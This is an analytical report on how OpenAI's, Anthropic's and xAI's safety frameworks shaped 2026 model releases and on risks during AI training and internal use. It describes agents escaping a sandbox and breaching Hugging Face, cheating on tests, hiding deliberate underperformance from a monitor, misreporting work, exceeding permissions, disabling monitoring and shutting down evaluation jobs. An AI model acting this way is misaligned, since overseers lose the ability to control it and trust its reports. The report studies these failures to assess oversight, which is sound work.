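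The pause was partial. By 18 August, OpenAI had moved some of Astra's training and testing into environments that met the requirements, but many other tasks were still waiting. It prioritized safety and alignment research. The wider security effort had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that a separate two-week pause in some training that summer was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety.

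OpenAI had also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to an official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI never published the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had made clear from the start that it would eventually release the model.

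On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Some of this success may have come from memory. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during it.

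OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections on a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into greater control in less than 12 hours.

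This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is not conclusive. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the system card describes in detail only two such successes by OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI's finding is plausible, but OpenAI had to use some judgement to conclude from these results that Astra met the whole threshold.

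An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI worked out much of that response while Astra's release was on hold. In August, when Astra was only possibly Critical, OpenAI paused just the work that didn't meet the new requirements. By the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The full halt in development that the framework prescribes for Critical models therefore never took effect.

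### Astra's release and its safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. The safeguards had to address both attackers using the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. For use outside OpenAI, a new system now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation that looks dangerous. The system runs at the same time as the model, so harm can occur before it steps in. It also cannot automatically pause some conversations that reach Astra through other companies' software.

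At launch, Astra would help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked functions such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend these in phases to vetted defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw can be attacked, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

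However, ordinary users had already faced limits before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% of the same requests with ordinary access, compared with 90% with Daybreak Blue. Astra's launch was more restrictive mainly because fewer people could get the advanced access at first.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share of attacks that got past the model's own refusals by about four-fifths. The difference is too large to be chance, but the test probably exaggerates it. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. The test covers only the model's own refusals,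 without the filters and monitoring that users also face.

The Critical designation probably did not cause most of this improvement. Astra's refusals of high-risk biology requests rose even more, from 5.8% to 97.3%, although both models had the same High classification for biology. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released later in September and treated as only High for cybersecurity, refused 79.8% and 87.5% of the cyber requests. New training methods evidently helped the whole family of models, though OpenAI may have developed those methods partly because it expected to reach the Critical threshold.

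Other changes are easier to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6, so the new monitoring of outside use appears to depend on Astra's classification. OpenAI also paused non-compliant work because it judged that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI released Astra despite some worrying findings. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to score badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures on one test, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI conceded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if Astra attempted it. This weakens any threshold based on test scores, because a model could stay below the threshold by hiding its abilities. OpenAI went ahead largely because Astra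 followed security restrictions better than its predecessor in other tests, and because the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it.

The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while working as an agent, and said that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. These tests concerned oversight rather than the cybersecurity threshold, and no rule required OpenAI to wait for them.

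### Could a threshold have stopped a launch?

The release of all four models does not show whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds had any effect. OpenAI's framework allows it to deploy a model above a threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a developer could release every model either by following this rule perfectly or by always lowering its standards to fit the launch date. Distinguishing the two would require a case in which the safeguards were clearly inadequate when the company wanted to launch.

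GPT-5.3-Codex came closest to such a case. Testers had broken one of its main safeguards, and OpenAI had no adequate system for the internal risks that its framework appeared to cover. OpenAI released the model anyway. It relied on the model's other safeguards to stop attackers, and it interpreted the framework in a way that avoided the internal requirements. Neither decision proves bad faith. Every known defence against jailbreaks has some weaknesses, so requiring a perfect defence would block every launch. But the release shows how much a developer can decide for itself when it both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it.

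*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) made a similar point before any of the 2026 cases. OpenAI still added protections, so the framework evidently had some influence. The paper's argument matters most for future models, because OpenAI's past conduct does not oblige it to act the same way when a delay would cost more.

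Even an explicit ban does not always prevent a release. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half of the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the rule in its framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Like OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI avoided a requirement by interpreting its scope narrowly.

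Astra is better evidence that a threshold can constrain a developer. OpenAI stopped work it wanted to continue, spent heavily on monitoring and delayed a flagship model, all before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. This counts against the view that developers act only on minor products. But the unusually intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI other reasons to be careful. The formal designation on 1 September was also much less disruptive than it would have been on 7 August, because most of the safeguards were ready. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or restricting some models, but that neither was stopping.

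It is harder to judge whether the safeguards reduced harm. The lack of a known catastrophe is very weak evidence that they did, because severe attacks would probably be rare even without safeguards. Suppose a model had a 2% chance of contributing to a severe attack in its first year without safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them. Someone who began with even odds that the safeguards worked should be only 50.4% confident after a year in which the model contributed to no such attack. Tests against determined attackers are more informative, and by that measure Astra's safeguards look considerably stronger than those of GPT-5.3-Codex. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them before launch.

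All four releases count towards reach as defined earlier, because developers added safeguards that they probably would not have added at that point without a threshold. A stricter measure, counting only releases that were delayed or whose advanced functions were limited to certain users, would include GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra but neither of the 2025 cases. The four cases cannot show how many dangerous models the developers failed to flag. The whole process took less than a month with Astra, and none of the cases shows what a developer would do if a model were finished, rivals were close behind and adequate safeguards were still a year away.

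## Which releases were held back for reasons outside the thresholds?

In the four cases above, a threshold in the company's own framework helped shape the launch. Two of the strongest restrictions of 2026 arose for other reasons, and no threshold in the companies' frameworks appears to have required them. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the general public. In September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

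### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision to hold the model back largely to its cybersecurity skills. With little human guidance, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. It also solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from a public benchmark, on all ten attempts at each, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement.

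The jump is clearer in a test on the Firefox browser. Anthropic had earlier helped Mozilla, Firefox's developer, find and fix a set of flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, and it could use four separate flaws where Opus 4.6 could use one. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a success did not mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer. Outside testers also had Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network, and it completed an attack that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security.

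Under its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. It monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because defenders need many of the same functions as attackers. Most of the protection therefore came from choosing the partners carefully. This protection was imperfect, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), because members of a Discord group reportedly found the model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. The post adds that the programme grew in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

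According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, had no threshold for cyber operations. Its thresholds covered four other hazards: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research.

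Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all four thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It could not tell with confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it applied its usual filters. The sabotage threshold applied, as it had to some earlier models, and Anthropic rated that risk as very low but higher than before. It judged that the risk from new weapons would stay low even if everyone had access. Anthropic's scaling policy would apparently have allowed it to sell the model to the public.

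The policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of break-ins costing several billion dollars would fall well short of that. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for regulators, with a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. The footnote rules out only the scaling policy as a reason for holding back the release, so the compliance framework may have played some part.

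OpenAI, by contrast, had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity two months earlier, on much weaker evidence. So whether a threshold applied to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview depended on which company built it.

Anthropic was free to pause even when it wasn't required to, which left room for caution. It had made this clearer in its 2 April update, in response to readers' comments. By then, its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for more than a month, following a 24-hour internal review, so they probably had a good idea of what the model could do.

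Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and offered Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The Mythos Preview system card had outlined a similar approach. In generally available models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block clearly malicious uses, such as writing computer worms, and to block exploit development in most cases.

In September, OpenAI arranged Astra's launch in much the same way, but it was applying a cyber threshold and Anthropic had none. This suggests that a developer can restrict a dangerous model without a formal threshold. But OpenAI had Anthropic's example to follow, so the two decisions were not independent.

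### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it confirmed that it would not.

The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its authorised scope by going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

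CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A lazy model gives up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The trade-off is plausible because a model trained to finish the job may treat every barrier as an obstacle to work around. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program wants it to work around a missing file but not a missing permission.

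OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* introduced a new set of alignment tests and reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra lost some of that improvement.

The cancellation applied to one version of the model. OpenAI hoped to keep the base model, meaning the model before the later training that shapes its behaviour, and use it for future GPT-6 models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the root cause of the faults and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. The effect on customers was therefore closer to a delay. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused that month after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

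### A written standard or a judgement?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not explain the withdrawal. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. An agent that misreports its work poses a plausible and measurable risk, but the damage is usually limited and repairable. The closest entries in the framework are "research categories" such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

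Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and in November OpenAI wrote that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both statements imply that some standard existed, but neither includes a required score or identifies the test the model failed.

Altman made the decision sound less formal. According to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, a Greek report on his CNBC interview, he said that the model was slightly worse on some safety tests, that the decision was extra caution, and that the model posed no big, frightening risk. 杨's *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标* reports him saying that OpenAI often builds a model, finds that it falls short, improves it and releases it later.

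OpenAI most likely compared the model with its predecessor and judged how much decline it would accept. An internal rule that no model may be less aligned than the last would also fit the facts, and would reconcile Jain's "extremely high bar" with Altman's "slightly worse". But OpenAI has not described such a rule in its statements on the case.

The company was also changing its procedures at the time. In August it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November it had introduced its stage-by-stage reviews and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, so even this newer description does not establish who made the September decision.

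A written rule should also stop the release of a similar model later, whereas a one-off judgement would not bind OpenAI's leaders.

### Did the thresholds fail?

These two cases could mean that thresholds missed the most important decisions. Of the six releases discussed so far, four involved a delay, a cancellation or limits on who could use advanced functions. Thresholds account for two of those, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, but not for Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra, the only two models that the general public never received. Six prominent cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a framework can miss a serious hazard even when the people who wrote it were trying to anticipate such hazards.

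Reach is limited if some high-risk releases are dangerous only in ways the thresholds don't cover. Suppose this is true of five out of 20 high-risk releases. Even if screening and review worked perfectly for the other 15, reach could not exceed 75%. If screening caught 80% of those 15, it would flag 12 of the 20, so s would be 0.6.

Some hazards are also hard to list because they arise from a combination of traits. A tendency to exceed permissions is a nuisance in a weak model but could be very dangerous in one that can break into well-defended systems. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and its successor was probably at least as capable. OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity partly address this problem, but its framework has no threshold for the tendency itself.

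If Altman is right that GPT-6.1 Astra posed no frightening risk, it may not have been a high-risk release, and the thresholds did not miss much. Mythos Preview is the stronger example because Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for general release.

On another reading, the frameworks deserve more credit, because a company that promises to test for some dangers needs specialist staff, secure test environments and relationships with outside experts, which can also uncover dangers that no threshold covers. Anthropic had outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview for cyber risks, loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation. These are also the main systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and some of the tests in the system card relate to Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic therefore had reasons beyond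 its scaling policy to examine the model's cyber skills closely.

This explanation is only partly convincing. Much of the most worrying evidence about Mythos Preview came from trying it on real software, after nearly all of Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy for it. Anthropic might have done that work without any framework, since finding software flaws is also useful to its customers. At OpenAI, an accident seems to have mattered at least as much as the framework. The company dates its stricter alignment requirements to the Hugging Face attack in July.

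The two readings are compatible, because the testing done around thresholds can inform a decision even when the thresholds don't trigger it. In both cases, leaders who saw the evidence were free to ignore it. Neither decision counts towards reach as defined earlier, since no threshold-based review changed the outcome. A catch-all review, covering serious hazards that nobody listed in advance, would require leaders to take some of this evidence into account.

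### Commercial motives and missing records

Amodei's critics could point to several ulterior motives for the delay of Mythos Preview. A limited release saves scarce computing power, attracts publicity and builds goodwill with governments and large companies. The footnote about the scaling policy may also have been useful to Anthropic, because if the policy had required the restriction, Anthropic would have had to show that it had met the policy's conditions before releasing a similar model more widely. None of this shows that the stated reason was false, and the results on real software support that reason.

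The commercial pressures on OpenAI were mixed. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, guessed that the company had coordinated the news to lower expectations before its developer conference the next day. He also thought the withdrawal would disappoint developers who had been drawn to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic launched another model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*). Strong competition gave OpenAI more to lose by withdrawing the model, which is some evidence that it was sincere about safety.

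But OpenAI still had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, so launching a model that OpenAI's own tests had found to be less honest would have been awkward.

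Customers also pay for honesty about completed work, since a programmer cannot rely on an agent that reports running a test it never ran. Safety and commercial interest therefore favoured the same decision, so the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. A harder test would be a model with a dangerous fault that most customers never noticed.

Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages even though it was not releasing the model generally, so outsiders can examine much of its evidence. OpenAI normally publishes test results when it releases a model, but it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its public statements describe the model's faults without giving scores, so outsiders cannot check whether "slightly worse" is accurate.

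Outsiders also cannot count the decisions that companies never announce. If Altman is right that models often fall short and go back for improvement, restraint may be more common than these two cases suggest. But leaders may also have released other models despite seeing good reasons to hold them back. Some of this information could become public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one outside evaluator, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps and possible improvements.

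### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's image tools show what can happen when a hazard is missing from the framework and the company's leaders do not step in before launch. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often posted the results publicly in reply. Some of the people in the pictures were children.

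The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at users' prompts, so it could not tell how many of the images were altered photographs of real people who had not consented.

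xAI had a framework, but it was written for much larger disasters. The version published in August 2025 dealt with malicious use and with loss of control over AI systems. On malicious use, it concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Degrading pictures of individuals did not come close to that description, however many people they affected.

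A better capability test would not have helped much either, because image editing is common and mostly harmless. The danger came from combining weak restrictions with a public platform. A few trial requests before launch would probably have exposed the problem. The image tool was not a high-risk release by OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the case does not count against the reach of threshold-based review. It does show that a company could satisfy a framework for catastrophic risks and still release a product that injures many people.

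xAI and X added restrictions only after a public outcry. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, which left the tool available to anyone willing to pay. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

By then several governments had intervened. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of major new features before launching them, and the Commission was investigating, among other things, whether X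 had done so for Grok.

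## Does release review come too late for risks in training and internal use?

The European Commission wants to know whether X assessed Grok's risks before launch. A check just before launch would have been early enough for Grok's image tool, because the harm came from the public's use of it. A model that can break into computer systems may do damage sooner, while its developer is still training or testing it.

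Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such an accident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which quotes him, also describes less visible dangers. Researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards, so a malicious employee or a thief could get a more dangerous tool than any customer has. A model that writes research code could skew experiments on its successors. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

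Reach, as defined earlier, misses these dangers because it counts only releases. A company could therefore have a reach of 100% and still cause a serious accident with a model it has not released.

Waiting until release to review a model made sense when models could do little except answer questions. A model in development has few users, its abilities are still changing, and the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. These reasons are weaker for agents, which can act on other people's systems before anyone at the company notices.

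### When OpenAI's duties began

OpenAI's framework did not ignore the time before release. The table shows what the 2025 version required of a model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then work under those safeguards |
| Large-scale internal deployment | Safeguards against misalignment as well | The same safeguards as during development |
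| External deployment | Safeguards against misuse as well | Safeguards that also cover the risks of release |

At the High level, OpenAI had to guard against the model's own actions only once it deployed the model internally at large scale. Testing probably doesn't count as internal deployment, because OpenAI later described tests as part of the research stage and used "internal deployment" only for employees' practical work.

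Screening could start before release in some cases. OpenAI's screening covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of capability. OpenAI could also review an unfinished version of a model if it forecast a severe risk during development. Both provisions relied on OpenAI to recognise the danger in advance.

The order of steps in the framework was also a problem. To find out whether a model is High or Critical, OpenAI has to test its full capabilities, using a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. The most hazardous version may therefore be running before anyone knows which safeguards it needs.

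### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of this kind to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. While looking for the answers to the test, the models got out of that environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

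According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

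The test's design seems to have encouraged them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

No release review prevented this. The research model was not intended for release, and OpenAI's August account gives no capability level for it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but the public product's safeguards did not apply to the test. Those safeguards might have made a large difference, since OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

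In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off these safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove refusals, but it does not explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only records what the model does would not change the score. OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. When it later tested whether Astra would cheat in a similar way, it ran the safeguards in observation-only mode.

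What stood between the models and the outside world was an isolated environment, which OpenAI had checked beforehand, and the judgement of staff on call. Staff had several chances to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
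- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened a formal incident. It closed some of the holes and the tests resumed, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about six weeks after the first of these warnings. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm came three days later. A clear rule about who must stop a test, and on what evidence, might have helped, but a better launch review would not have.

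Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents comparable to OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Google did too, according to The Indian Express in September 2026.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had restrained an internal model without being forced to. Despite an instruction to keep its test results private, the unreleased model had got onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI withdrew it from internal use, improved the safeguards and brought it back. But Transformer calculates that the public did not hear about this until at least ten weeks after it happened.

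### Two pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

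It is hard to tell how much of this was due to a threshold. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. The threshold clearly led to one measure, which was to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, even in ordinary internal work. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required monitoring only in reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. Both rules are triggered by a model's capability and apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

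Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. eWeek overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If the monitored activity uses 100 units, monitoring adds 20, which is a sixth of the combined 120. A cluster also does work that the 20% figure does not include, such as updating a model during training. Even so, the overhead is large enough that a developer under pressure would be tempted to leave some activity unmonitored.

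When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident to test whether its new monitoring would have helped. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably overstates the system's effectiveness, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect such behaviour.

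A fairer test came on 20 September. An agent in training that should have had no access to the live internet found a gap in the restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert belonged to the most serious class, that delay was five times the limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

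In its safety case for training the model, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The model did no known harm, but OpenAI abandoned its training and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

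IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system works even when a job has no working shutdown mechanism of its own, which addresses one of the failures in September. It cannot shorten the time people take to decide whether to stop a job.

The two pauses are good evidence that a developer will interrupt valuable work for safety. In September, OpenAI stopped far more work than its framework had ever made it stop, and it did so over an event much less damaging than July's. But both pauses followed an escape, so they could only limit further harm.

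### Reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described stage-by-stage reviews in which a model's protections change as it moves from research to internal and then external deployment. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment.

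Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. Isolation then offers less protection, and OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. But in October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

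Each of these reviews can formally block a model. But OpenAI conducts them itself, so how well they work depends on whether its reviewers can refuse a model that the company badly wants to use.

The review before internal deployment would also have come too late for both escapes, because they happened during research. The agents reached Hugging Face during tests, and the September agent was still in training. A review at the end of research can keep a badly behaved model away from staff and company systems, which might have prevented the GitHub incident, but it cannot prevent an accident during research. Safety during research depends on the controls in place when training starts and on how quickly staff respond to warnings.

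### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic had tried a review before internal deployment, nine months before OpenAI described its own. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check the model's alignment before wide internal use. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

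*Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes about a dozen lightweight checks that ran in parallel. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security tested whether the model would try to smuggle out its weights or was hiding dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and examined what the model did. Until the 24-hour testing period ended, Anthropic kept the model out of internal tools where it could act as an agent.

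A day of review is long enough to find a common fault, but it can miss a rare one. If reviewers replay 3,000 typical tasks and see no dangerous action, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If staff then give the model 50,000 tasks a week, that rate would still allow up to 50 dangerous actions a week. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise every dangerous action and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. The second assumption is doubtful for Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

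A day is also too short to reveal behaviour that takes weeks to develop. At OpenAI, an agent first sent another agent an unauthorised message on 12 May, two months before the breach.

Anthropic's later findings fit these limits. The system card calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had trained, by essentially every available measure. But in testing and early internal use, the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online post about the document. In rare cases, earlier versions also appeared to hide what they had done. Once, when a user asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down every evaluation job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

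The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved. This is reassuring for outside partners, who received the final version, but less so about the 24-hour review, which was meant to protect Anthropic from an early version. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that internal use exposed problems in its safety processes, and warns that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

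The review was still worth doing. It took Anthropic one day and could have caught a plainly destructive model. But it did not show that the model was safe to use widely, and it led to no reported change to the model or its access. A stronger review would have widened access gradually, so that each group of users added evidence before the next group started.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable".

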